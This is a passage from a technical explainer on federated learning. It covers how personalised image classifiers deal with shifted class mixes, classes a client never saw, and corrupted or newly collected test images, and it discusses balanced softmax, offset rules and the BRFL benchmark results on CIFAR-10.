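where nⱼ is the number of training photos of class j. This is the ordinary softmax with log nⱼ added to each score. Training fits the sum of the two to p(j|x), and since log nⱼ already accounts for the class mix, zⱼ needs to represent only log p(x|j). In use, the model leaves out the counts. With 900 cats and 100 dogs, a model that scores the unclear photo log 4 higher for dog than for cat gives cat 69% during training, which matches the data, and dog 80% in use. Menon and colleagues' logit-adjusted loss is the same when τ = 1. On their uneven CIFAR-10 it gave an error of 22.3%, almost the same as the exact correction after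 training.

An older approach multiplies the loss on each photo by a weight that is larger for rare classes. Menon and colleagues note that this has little effect once the network fits every training photo, because a loss of zero remains zero whatever its weight. In Chen and Chao's federated experiments on CIFAR-10, a global model trained with this kind of weighting reached 65.8% accuracy on a class-balanced test set, compared with 68.6% for the ordinary loss and about 77% for balanced softmax. They attribute the success of balanced softmax to consistency between clients. When every client is trained to recognise all classes equally well, the clients' updates agree better and their average improves.

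The balanced loss improved the global model but made the clients' own models worse. When tested on each client's own class mix, the locally trained models averaged 85.1% with the ordinary loss and 76.1% with the balanced loss, slightly below the global model's 76.7%. Fine-tuning them on the client's data with the ordinary loss brought them back to 84.5%. FedRoD, which has two heads, reached 86.4%.

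The table shows the trade-off as the number of unclear photos each model gets wrong per 1,000 photos. It uses the same invented figures of 20% and 5% as before.

| Class mix in use | Personalised model, trained on 90% cats | Balanced model | Model corrected for the true mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% cats, 10% dogs | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| 50% cats, 50% dogs | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 10% cats, 90% dogs | 180 | 5 | 5 |

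The balanced model is a reasonable choice when the new class mix is unknown, but it does worse than the personalised model while the owner's habits stay the same. In principle, the client can avoid this by adjusting the balanced model's scores. Adding log p(j) turns them back into personalised scores, and adding log q(j) fits them to a new mix.

Combining balancing methods can overcorrect. If a client trains with the balanced loss and then subtracts the logarithm of its class mix, the model assigns a 69% probability to "dog" for a photo that is four times as likely under "cat". Menon and colleagues advise against this combination. Ren and colleagues found a similar problem when they combined balanced softmax with sampling every class equally often.

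A balanced loss may also leave some bias. Bhat and colleagues applied their correction to networks already trained with such a loss, and in one case accuracy on the uneven CIFAR-10 rose from 80.8% to 85.8%. *No Fear of Classifier Biases* (2023) reports that the balanced loss usually improves on federated averaging but doesn't fully remove the head's bias. Its own method fixes the head's weights in advance so clients cannot bias them, and the resulting global models were much more accurate than FedRoD's.

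The balanced softmax has another weakness on clients with very uneven classes. On a phone that holds only cat photos, it always gives cat a probability of 1 because every other count is zero, so the loss is zero and the phone learns nothing. On any phone, the head weights for missing animals receive no updates and can become outdated, as *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (2023) points out. *CalFAT* adds a small constant to every class's share so that none is zero. *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning* combines the balanced softmax with the ordinary one, which updates those weights again but lets the client's class frequencies partly affect the scores.

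## Classes a client never saw in training

At α = 0.1, a phone with 500 photos typically lacks about five of the ten animals, so the next hedgehog its owner photographs may well be the first on that phone. If the phone had a few hedgehog photos, adding log(q(y)/p(y)) to the hedgehog score would adjust it to the new class mix. With no hedgehog photos, p(y) = 0 and that term has no finite value. A perfectly calibrated model would give "hedgehog" a probability of zero for every photo, and multiplying that probability by a ratio could not raise it.

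Adding imaginary photos of every animal to the phone's training counts gives an unseen class a finite correction, but its size depends on how many are added. Suppose the phone has 500 real training photos, none of hedgehogs, and hedgehogs now make up 10% of new photos. Adding one imaginary photo of each animal gives a correction of log 51 = 3.9, while adding a hundredth of a photo of each gives log 5,001 = 8.5. The phone has no data for choosing between these values. Even the right correction would not supply p(x|y) for hedgehogs, because the phone has no training photos of them. The ability to recognise a hedgehog has to come from the global model, and training on the owner's photos can remove it.

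### How training lowers the score of an absent class

For a single photo, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit zⱼ is p(j) − 1 if j is the correct class and p(j) if it isn't. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the correct class's score and lowers all the others. On a phone without hedgehogs, "hedgehog" is never correct. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, write out what this does to the hedgehog weights w in the head:

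w ← w − η Σᵢ pᵢ hᵢ,

where η is the step size, hᵢ is the feature vector of photo i, and pᵢ is the probability of "hedgehog" that the model gives that photo. For an animal that the phone does hold, a second sum pulls the weights towards the feature vectors of its own photos. Hedgehogs have no such sum.

On a new photo with feature vector h, the update changes the hedgehog score by −η Σᵢ pᵢ (hᵢ · h). Many extractors end by replacing negative entries with zero, so no product hᵢ · h is negative. With such an extractor held fixed, the update cannot raise the hedgehog score on any photo, including photos of hedgehogs. The score falls most on photos that resemble the ones already on the phone.

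More local epochs (passes through the client's data) push the score z for "hedgehog" down further, but more and more slowly. When the probability of "hedgehog" is small, it is roughly proportional to exp(z), so z falls at a rate proportional to exp(z). If the other scores stay fixed, z then falls like the logarithm of the training time. Each tenfold increase in the number of passes lowers z by about 2.3, which cuts the odds of "hedgehog" tenfold.

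Li and colleagues saw this slowing when they trained a network on eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes for 50 epochs. The gradients on the two missing classes' weights started large and fell nearly to zero by the end. After one epoch, the two sets of weights were almost identical, so the head could hardly tell the two classes apart. That network did not start from a global model, whereas a personalised model usually does.

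Starting from a global model doesn't stop a client's model from losing accuracy on classes missing from the client's data. *Learning From Drift* (2023) tracked accuracy on present and absent classes while clients trained on CIFAR-10, and found that models trained with existing methods completely lost the ability to recognise the absent ones. In *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2024) examined a client that lacked at least six of the ten classes. After one local update, the client's model was far less accurate on those classes than the global model, and its accuracy on one of them was close to zero.

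Guo and colleagues saw a similar fall with a loss that balances the classes. This loss doesn't change the missing classes' weights, so the damage presumably comes from changes in the extractor and the other classes' weights. To counter it, they train the client's model to reproduce the global model's probabilities for the missing classes on the client's own photos. This compares the missing classes only with one another, so it preserves their order but doesn't constrain their probabilities relative to those of the classes on the phone.

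During training, Li and colleagues multiply each missing class's logit by a factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks the update to its weights by the same factor. Across eight combinations of data set and network, this raised the global model's average accuracy from 64.0% to 66.6%. But they apply this scaling only to the model that the client sends to the server. They fit the client's own model with the ordinary softmax, because they assume that the client will never need the classes it lacks.

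If that assumption holds, ignoring those classes helps. In another of their experiments, a network trained on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 was less accurate on a chosen subset of classes than a network trained on that subset alone, and the gap widened as the subset shrank.

### The accuracy ceiling

Let s be the share of new photos that show animals from the client's training data. Total accuracy is then

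accuracy = s · (accuracy on seen animals) + (1 − s) · (accuracy on unseen animals).

If the model never predicts an unseen animal, the second term is zero, so accuracy equals s times the accuracy on seen animals and can't exceed s. Suppose 40% of the photos show unseen animals and the model gets 90% of the others right. Its accuracy is 54%, and getting every seen animal right would raise that only to 60%. Using estimates of the new class frequencies to correct the model doesn't remove this limit if the correction covers only seen animals.

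In an out-of-client test at α = 0.1, roughly half of the photos come from classes that the client lacks, so the highest possible accuracy is about 50%, and actual scores can be much lower. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients at this α and fine-tuned a global model on each. The models averaged 87.2% on their own clients' test data and 16.7% on other clients' data. Missing classes alone can't explain a score that low, because a model that perfectly recognised only its client's two most common classes would score 20% on an even mix of the ten classes. The models therefore probably did almost as badly on classes with just a few training photos as on classes with none.

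### Choosing an offset without any examples

The ceiling disappears once the model starts predicting unseen classes. Mai and colleagues add one constant to every unseen class's score. This works because fine-tuning moves the weights of those classes in nearly the same direction, which leaves the differences between them intact. When the fine-tuned networks had to choose among only the unseen classes, they were at least as accurate as before fine-tuning.

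The log-ratio formula doesn't give the size of the constant. Mai and colleagues tried two rules for choosing it that need no images of the absent classes. The average-gap rule uses the fine-tuning images to measure how far the absent classes' scores fall below those of the present classes other than each image's correct class. The hidden-class rule splits the present classes into two groups, treats one as absent, and picks the constant that balances accuracy between the groups.

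The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first three columns of figures are averages over two collections of drawings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. The last two cover VTAB (a set of varied image-recognition tasks) and Office-Home (everyday objects in four visual styles).

| Model | Fine-tuning classes | Absent classes | All classes | All classes, VTAB | All classes, Office-Home |
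|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.6 | 58.3 | 63.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 3.5 | 43.3 | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| With the average-gap rule | 80.3 | 30.5 | 55.9 | 66.8 | 65.0 |
| With the hidden-class rule | 60.1 | 54.0 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 72.2 |
| With the best constant, chosen on the test data | 73.6 | 47.6 | 60.8 | 69.3 | 72.7 |

Neither rule is consistently better, and on VTAB the hidden-class rule did worse than no correction. Whether a correction helps also depends on how often the absent classes appear. On the ImageNet renditions, the average-gap rule lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning classes by 1.0 point and raised it on the absent classes by 27.0, so it raises total accuracy if more than about 4% of new images show absent classes. The break-even share is about 30% for the hidden-class rule, which lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning classes by 21.2 points and raised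 it on the absent ones by 50.5. A small offset, or none, is better for a phone whose owner rarely photographs a new animal.

### Whether fine-tuning damages the shared features

An offset can help only if the features still distinguish hedgehogs from other animals. Jiang and Lin cite a result on linear models that gives a reason why the features might not. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved it in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They study a model that predicts a number, f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B is the extractor and the vector v is the head. They compare full fine-tuning, which changes both, with training only the head.

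For example, suppose each input has two entries, the extractor adds them, and the head multiplies the sum by v. The correct answer is the sum, so the extractor is already perfect and v should be 1. The second entry is zero in all the training inputs. If v starts at 0 and only the head trains, v reaches 1 and the model is right for every input.

Full fine-tuning changes the extractor and v at the same time. The extractor's weight on the first entry grows from 1 to 1.27, while v reaches only 0.79. Their product is 1, so the training error is zero. The extractor's weight on the second entry stays at 1 because no training input used it, so for an input of (0, 1) the model outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

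Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. If L is the expected squared error on the new inputs, then at every moment of full fine-tuning

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

Here φ measures how far the head starts from the ideal head, ε bounds how far the extractor starts from an ideal one, k is the number of features, and w\* holds the ideal model's weights on the inputs. The smallest average squared size of the new inputs in any direction is σ, and cos θ measures how much the extractor relies on directions that the training inputs lack. The bound holds throughout training, so it still applies if training stops early. They also prove that as the initial extractor approaches the ideal one, the error from training only the head becomes negligible compared with the error from full fine-tuning.

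These results apply to a linear network trained with squared loss and very small steps. They require that one ideal extractor and head fit both old and new data, that the initial extractor is close to ideal, and that the new inputs extend in directions absent from the training inputs. The head must also start far from its ideal value, as a randomly initialised head does.

Across ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning of deep networks averaged 85.1% accuracy on data like the training data and 59.3% on the shifted data. Training only the head averaged 82.9% and 66.2%, while training the head first and then the whole network averaged 85.7% and 68.9%. Full fine-tuning still beat head-only training on the two shifted data sets that closely copied the original ones.

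Those tests changed how the classes looked but did not add classes missing from the fine-tuning data. A personalised model also usually starts with the global model's head, which should make φ smaller and the bound weaker. Chen and colleagues adapt the theory to this case by giving each client's ideal head a shared part and a private part of size λ. If training starts from a perfect extractor and the shared part of the head, one step of full fine-tuning distorts the extractor in proportion to λ. Training the head first gives an error across all clients no higher than full fine-tuning does. If the clients' inputs differ too, the proof covers only values of λ below some threshold.

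Their experiments suggest that feature distortion is not the main problem when clients differ only in class mix. On DomainNet, where the clients' images differ in style, training the head first raised accuracy on other clients' data from 42.5% to 57.5%. In the Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 16.7% to 17.7%. This evidence is indirect, because training the head first still lowers the missing classes' scores, which could hide an improvement in the features.

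The test by Mai and colleagues that ignored the head avoids that difficulty. For the improvement it found in the absent classes' features, they offer a partial explanation, also based on a linear network. One training step changes the feature vector of a new image x by

−(η/N) Σᵢ gᵢ (xᵢ · x),

where N is the number of training images in the step and gᵢ is the gradient for the feature vector of image xᵢ. In the small example above, the product xᵢ · x is zero for the input (0, 1), so its feature stays put while the others change. Photos of hedgehogs and dogs share fur, grass and lighting, so their products are usually positive and their features move together. If the change suits the owner's photos in general, hedgehogs benefit as well. Less similar classes should benefit less, and when Mai and colleagues fine-tuned on related groups such as dogs alone, the improvement was indeed smaller.

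Freezing the head doesn't reliably protect the missing classes. On Office-Home, full fine-tuning raised the missing classes' accuracy on this head-free measure from 73.7% to 75.8%, but fine-tuning with a frozen head lowered it to 69.5%. Mai and colleagues suspect that when the head can't change to favour the available classes, the extractor does so instead.

### Classes missing on one phone and classes new to everyone

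Hedgehogs are a locally unseen class if this phone never held a photo of one but other phones did. The global model can still recognise them, and Jiang and Lin keep its head available after deployment because it covers all classes. Pangolins are a different problem if no phone ever held a photo of one, because no model in the federation has a class for them. *Towards Unbiased Training in Federated Open-world Semi-supervised Learning* (2023) uses "locally unseen" differently, for a class that every client counts among its unseen classes, and calls a class "globally unseen" if only some clients do.

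Other clients can also supply the missing training signal for the weights of a class that a client never saw. *Federated Learning under Partially Class-Disjoint Data via Manifold Reshaping* (2024) considers three classes in a plane, where each client holds only two. Each client's decision weights then point in the wrong direction, but knowing the centre of the missing class is enough to correct them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Subgraph Federated Learning for Local Generalization*, apply a related idea to networks of linked items, such as papers linked by citations. Clients condense their information about each class into a few synthetic examples, which the server combines and sends to all clients. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on new items from classes that a client lacked.

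None of this helps to classify the pangolin, which appeared on no phone during training. The global model's softmax probabilities over the ten albums add up to 1, so it assigns the photo to another animal's album. The accuracy ceiling therefore applies to the global model too, where s is now the share of photos whose animals appeared on at least one phone. The app can become more useful only by detecting photos of unseen animals or declining to classify them.

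Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, ask when a new class can be detected in principle. In their setting, the known classes may change in frequency but not in appearance, one new class may appear, and the learner has a batch of unlabelled new data. Even unlimited data may not show whether the new class is present. On the earlier phone, 60% of dog photos show floppy ears, 30% pointed ears and 10% none, while 60% of cat photos show pointed ears and 40% none. Suppose 1,000 new photos include 300 with floppy ears, 450 with pointed ears and 250 with none. They could equally show 500 dogs and 500 cats, or 400 dogs, 400 cats and 200 of a new animal, of which 60 have floppy ears, 90 pointed ears and 50 none.

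The learner needs an assumption about how the new class differs from the known ones to rule out this ambiguity. Garg and colleagues prove that there must be a set of inputs that the new class never produces and from which the known classes' proportions can be determined. This condition is not sufficient, because two such sets can imply different proportions. It is sufficient if every known class has some inputs that no other class produces, old or new. It is also sufficient if the new class shares no inputs with the known classes and the known classes' distributions are distinct enough to determine their proportions.

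The method first estimates how the known classes' frequencies have changed, then trains a classifier to separate the reweighted old data from the new data. On seven data sets, it was 10 to 25% more accurate than general-purpose methods. The guarantees no longer hold if the known classes also change in appearance. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that the conditions for label shift are then insufficient.

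A phone that must sort each photo as it arrives has no such batch to learn from, but it can decline to answer. *TPFL* (Chen and Zhu, 2024) replaces the softmax with a model that outputs an amount of evidence for each class. With K classes and total evidence E, the model's uncertainty is K/(K + E). For ten classes, this is 100% when there is no evidence and 10% when E = 90. The model abstains when its uncertainty is above a chosen threshold. Chen and Zhu trained clients on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on photos of house numbers, which no client had seen. Their models were more uncertain about these photos than models trained with the other methods they tested. But house numbers look nothing like CIFAR's animals and vehicles, and a new class that resembles a known one, such as ferrets for a client trained on cats, would probably be harder to detect.

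Abstaining based only on the personalised model's uncertainty has another drawback, because that uncertainty may be just as high for a hedgehog as for a pangolin. Chen and Zhu found many images that the global model classified correctly and the personalised model got wrong. The phone should therefore check the global model's prediction before abstaining, or it will reject hedgehogs that the global model can already recognise.

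## Corrupted and naturally shifted images when the class mix stays the same

A scratched phone lens makes every animal harder to recognise without changing which animals appear in the photos or how often. Researchers imitate such changes by corrupting existing test images or collecting new ones. If the class mix stays the same, a personalised model can still base its predictions on which animals its owner usually photographs, and this can hide how much the change has harmed its ability to recognise them.

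### Corrupted copies of existing images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that corrupt an image in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. They made ImageNet-C by applying these programs to test images from ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. They made CIFAR-10-C from CIFAR-10 in the same way.

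| Group | Corruptions | Some of the causes they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | enlarging or compressing a file |

Artificial corruption seems to be a fair substitute for natural corruption, at least for blur. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 naturally blurry photos and found that performance on artificial blur tracked performance on these photos.

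In their federated test, Jiang and Lin apply one of the 15 corruptions, chosen at random, to each image at the highest severity. They consider this more realistic than testing one corruption at a time, but some real faults, such as a scratched lens, damage every photo in the same way.

### Newly collected images

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) repeated the steps that had produced CIFAR-10 to make a new data set, now called CIFAR-10.1. The original images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under search keywords. They traced each CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and chose about 2,000 new images with the same mix of keywords. Matching only the classes would not have been enough, because a class can have an unusual mix of keywords. The most common keyword among CIFAR-10's airplanes, for example, is "stealth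 bomber". Even so, the accuracy of two widely used families of networks fell from about 93% on CIFAR-10 to about 85% on the new images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2 from new Flickr photos in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Paid workers marked which photos showed a given class, and the researchers used their selections to build three test sets of ten photos per class. Compared with the original test set, accuracy fell by 12 points on average in the set that best matched how often workers had selected the original photos. It rose by 2 points in the set of photos that workers selected most often. Both sets had the same source and class mix, so the choice of photos alone moved accuracy by 14 points. Jiang and Lin use the first of these two sets. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later estimate that correcting for statistical bias in how that set was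 built cuts the drop to 3.6 points.

Researchers who corrupt images know exactly what changed. Recht and colleagues, who collected new photos instead, could not say which properties made them harder to classify, but suggested object size, photo filters and unusual poses as possible causes.

ImageNet-R changes the images much more. Hendrycks and colleagues gathered 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet excludes drawings and paintings, so the textures are mostly new to a network trained on it. ResNet-50, a standard image network, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photos of these classes and 63.9% of the ImageNet-R images.

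To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) downloaded ordinary photos of 200 classes, deleted every one that their ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, and picked clear examples from the rest. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly photos. People classify about 90% of the final 7,500 images correctly, while DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, gets about 2%. ImageNet-A is useful for finding weaknesses, but because its photos were selected for being hard to classify, accuracy on it doesn't estimate how often a phone would misclassify photos in daily use.

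To match each client's class mix in the ImageNet sets, Jiang and Lin use only the 86 classes that ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R share. CIFAR-10.1 is small for this purpose. Split among 20 clients, it gives each about 100 images, so an animal class that makes up 2% of a client's mix has about two images.

### What a changed image does inside the network

Noise adds fine texture to a photo and blur removes it, so the early layers produce different outputs for the same dog. These differences carry through the later layers and may move the dog's feature vector into a region that the head classifies as cats, or into one that contained no training examples.

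Corrupted or shifted images also disrupt batch normalisation, which many networks use between layers. It rescales each feature z to (z − μ)/σ, using a mean μ and a standard deviation σ recorded during training. Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and fog lowers these to 1 and 0.5. The rescaled feature then has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but the next layer was trained on inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

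In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) found that error on ImageNet-C was higher for corruptions that moved the batch normalisation statistics further. To test whether the mismatch causes errors, they replaced the statistics recorded in training with those of the corrupted images. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports a significant improvement from the same change. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured ResNet-50's accuracy on uncorrupted images at about 76%, so the new statistics recovered just under a third of the loss. Most of the loss therefore comes from changes that rescaling each feature separately cannot undo.

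Jiang and Lin avoid batch normalisation because it causes problems in federated training. Their small network has no normalisation layers, and their two larger ones use methods that compute statistics afresh from each image. Outdated statistics therefore can't explain the accuracy their models lose under corruption. Computing statistics from each image doesn't solve the problem. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, networks that did this performed better than networks with outdated batch statistics but worse than networks with corrected ones.

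Noise can also push a network's predictions towards the class mix of its training data, an effect that matters more for personalised models. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) added increasing noise to CIFAR-10 images and measured how strongly each layer responded. The response shrank in the later layers because the features aligned less with the directions that the weights pick out. The output then depended mostly on the network's constant terms, such as the offsets. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero to isolate these terms, the resulting probabilities closely matched the class mix of the training data.

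The same pattern appeared across eight data sets, with test images that included CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-R. The more the test inputs differed from the training inputs, the closer the predictions tended to come to the best guess that ignores the input, which for an ordinary classifier is the training class mix. Adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network, are an exception, and Kang and colleagues don't yet know which properties of a shift determine how far the effect goes. Their theory covers only a simplified network, in which the offset depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary and reflects the whole class mix only if those examples do.

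All ten classes are equally common in CIFAR-10, so a network that falls back on the class mix gives each a probability of 10%, which does not help classify an image. Kang and colleagues did not study personalised models, but if the tendency carries over, a model trained on a phone whose images are 90% cats would fall back on "cat", which would be correct for about 90% of that phone's images.

### Why the class mix hides the damage

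Suppose 90% of the photos on a phone show cats and 10% show dogs, and the only clue in each photo is the shape of the muzzle, which indicates the right animal 96% of the time. A dog-shaped muzzle is then 24 times as likely in a dog photo as in a cat photo (0.96/0.04). Cats are nine times as common, so by Bayes' rule the odds are 24 to 9 that a photo with a dog-shaped muzzle shows a dog. A personalised model and a model that assumes equal frequencies therefore both choose the animal the muzzle indicates, and both score 96%.

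When corruption makes the clue right only 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 4. A dog-shaped muzzle no longer outweighs the nine-to-one ratio of cats to dogs, so the personalised model labels every photo a cat and scores 90%. The other model still classifies by the clue and scores 80%.

| How often the clue is right | Likelihood ratio | Model that assumes equal frequencies | Personalised model, 90% cats | Dogs it recognises | Personalised model, 50% cats |
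|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 24 | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 80% | 4 | 80% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 90% | 0% | 50% |

Real photos vary in clarity, so a real model would lose its dogs gradually instead of all at once.

The 90% accuracy benefits an owner whose habits don't change, although the model puts every dog photo in the cat album. But the score is the same in the last three rows, even though the muzzle carries no information in the last one. High accuracy on corrupted images therefore does not show that a model's features are robust when the class mix is unchanged. The same applies to accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and the ImageNet sets when each client keeps its class mix.

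Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions. This measure works well on ImageNet, where always giving the same answer scores 0.1%. But on a phone where 90% of the photos are of cats, always answering "cat" scores 90% under every corruption, so a program that doesn't use the photo at all would appear robust.

A more uneven class mix can hide more of the effect of corruption on accuracy. On the three example phones, with Dirichlet parameters of 0.1, 1 and 10, the most common animal makes up 70%, 29% and 15% of the photos. An uneven mix also leaves fewer likely alternatives for each image. On the first phone, a personalised model mainly has to distinguish a blurred dog from cats, whereas a model that assumes equal frequencies has to consider nine other animals. Corruption should therefore reduce the accuracy of personalised models least where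 the clients differ most.

The example generously assumes that the personalised model accounts for how unreliable the clue has become. A model trained only on clear photos may not. If it still treats the clue as 24 to 1 evidence when the clue is right only 60% of the time, it follows the clue and scores 60%, no better than the model that assumes equal frequencies. The class mix protects a model when corruption weakens the evidence in its scores, but much less when the evidence stays strong and points to the wrong animal. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that such weakening is common. ImageNet-A is closer to the second case, since it contains only photos for which the networks used to select them gave the correct class a probability of 15% or less. Jiang and Lin found these photos too hard for every method they tested, even though each client kept its class mix. A mix spread over 86 classes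 is also a weaker guide than one dominated by cats.

### Tests that separate the class mix from the features

The easiest check, which needs no new data, is to report each model's accuracy next to the score from always guessing the client's most common class. In the example, both are 90% when the clue is right 80% of the time or less, which reveals the problem.

Class-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, also reveals this failure. For the personalised model it falls from 96% to 50%. But it falls to 50% whether the clue is right 80% of the time or 50%, because the model ignores the clue in both cases. It therefore shows that the model no longer recognises the dogs, but not whether the features could still identify them. To test the features, researchers can first correct the model's scores for an even class mix. When the clue is right 80% of the time, the corrected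 model follows it again and scores 80%. Researchers could also run Mai and colleagues' head-free test on corrupted images. All these measures need enough images of the client's rare classes, and 100 images per client are too few.

Another design scores the model with neither change, with a new class mix, with changed images, and with both. If corruption leaves the clue right 60% of the time, the personalised model's score falls from 96% to 90% on the old mix and from 96% to 50% on an even one. A model whose features withstood the corruption would lose little on either mix. Jiang and Lin tested each change alone, and tested both together by corrupting photos taken from other clients.

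If the test includes photos from other clients, the overall drop in accuracy understates the damage from corruption. A personalised model already misclassifies almost all photos of classes missing from its client's training data, so corruption can hardly lower its accuracy on them. Testing only on animals in the client's training data, with equal numbers of each, avoids this.

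## A controlled comparison of the two shifts on CIFAR-10

Comparing the effects of corruption and label shift (a change in class mix) requires testing the same trained model on each separately. Jiang and Lin did this in BRFL, a benchmark for robust federated learning presented at ICLR 2023. Label shift hurt a fine-tuned model's performance far more than corruption did when clients had very different class mixes, but corruption hurt it more when clients were nearly alike.

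### One model, four tests

Jiang and Lin divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients with a Dirichlet split and trained for 100 rounds. In every round, each client trained the global model on its own images for five epochs and sent the result to the server. Each client also fine-tuned a separate copy of the global model for one epoch to get a personalised model. The network was small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The results are averages over three random seeds.

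Each client's model then gets four tests:

- Own data: held-out images from the client itself.
- Corrupted: the same images, each with one of the 15 corruptions at severity 5, the highest level.
- Naturally shifted: images from CIFAR-10.1, divided so that each client keeps the class mix of its training data.
- Out-of-client: images drawn at random from the other clients' test sets, as many as in the client's own test.

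The corrupted and naturally shifted tests thus change only how the images look, and the out-of-client test changes only the class mix. At α = 0.1, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | Own data | Corrupted | Naturally shifted | Out-of-client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (global model) | 64.3 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 64.3 |
| FedAvg with fine-tuning | 87.8 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 32.6 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 23.5 points on the client's own data, 28.8 points on corrupted images and 30.9 points on naturally shifted images, but it halved accuracy on other clients' images.

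FedAvg, which serves as a control, scored 64.3% on both the clients' own tests and the out-of-client tests. The two averages should agree, because FedAvg uses one model throughout and, across all clients, both kinds of test draw on the same pool of images. The out-of-client images are therefore no harder in themselves, and the fine-tuned models lost 55 points on them because each was classifying images from clients with other class mixes.

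For a model that doesn't change during use, the expected score on BRFL's mixed test is the mean of the four scores above (57.7% for FedAvg and 70.6% for the fine-tuned models), so it adds no information. The mixed test can be more informative for methods that adapt as images arrive, because earlier images then affect later predictions.

The fine-tuned models' lead on the mixture also depends on weighting the four tests equally. If a client's new images come partly from its old class mix and partly from other clients' mixes, with no change in appearance, the fine-tuned model is more accurate only when fewer than 43% of the images come from other clients' mixes (23.5/55.2).

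### The order reverses as clients become more alike

Jiang and Lin repeated the experiment with clients that were more similar to each other. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell below its level on the client's own data.

| α | Loss to corruption | Loss to label shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 55 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 17 | 3 |

The loss to natural shift also rose, from 7 points at α = 0.1 to 15 at α = 10.

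At α = 0.1, replacing one in eight of a client's images with images from other clients would reduce performance as much as severely corrupting every image (6.9/55.2). At α = 1, about 70% of the images would have to be replaced to have the same effect, and at α = 10 even replacing all of them would reduce performance less than corruption does.

The accuracy formula shows why the loss to label shift falls so quickly. Let p(j) be the share of class j in the client's own data, q(j) its share in the out-of-client test, and a(j) the model's accuracy on that class. Label shift leaves a(j) unchanged, so the loss is

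Σⱼ (p(j) − q(j)) · a(j) = δ · (A₊ − A₋).

Here δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class shares in the two mixes, which is the share of images that would have to change class to turn one mix into the other. A₊ is the average accuracy on classes that become rarer in the test, and A₋ is the average accuracy on classes that become more common. Both averages weight each class by how much its share changes.

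δ, measured against an even mix, averages about 71% at α = 0.1, 35% at α = 1 and 12% at α = 10. Dividing the losses by these figures gives accuracy gaps, A₊ − A₋, of roughly 78, 51 and 22 points. So when clients are more alike, the test data differ less from the client's own, and the model favours the client's usual classes less. These gaps are estimates because they use the average δ over all Dirichlet draws, not the class mixes in the experiment.

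The accuracy lost to label shift depends on more than the distance between class mixes. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) reports a non-federated experiment with three classes that changed the training data and kept the original test set. Uneven class mixes lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average, while noise lowered it by about 20 points. The most uneven mix had a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, of 0.29. A Dirichlet split at α = 1 is not much further from an even mix, averaging about 0.37, yet label shift at that setting lowered the fine-tuned models' accuracy by 18 points. One likely reason is the number of training images in the rarest class. With three classes, that class may still have many, whereas a client with ten classes at α = 1 may have only a few dozen.

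### Whether the class mix hides the damage from corruption

A personalised model that falls back on its client's class mix should lose less accuracy to corruption than the global model, but only if that mix is uneven. Jiang and Lin's results fit this prediction. At α = 0.1, corruption lowered accuracy by 12.2 points for FedAvg and 6.9 points for the fine-tuned models on the same images. At α = 10, the losses were 16.8 and 16.9 points. Natural shift gave the same pattern, with losses of 14.2 and 6.8 points at α = 0.1, and 15.7 and 15.4 points at α = 10.

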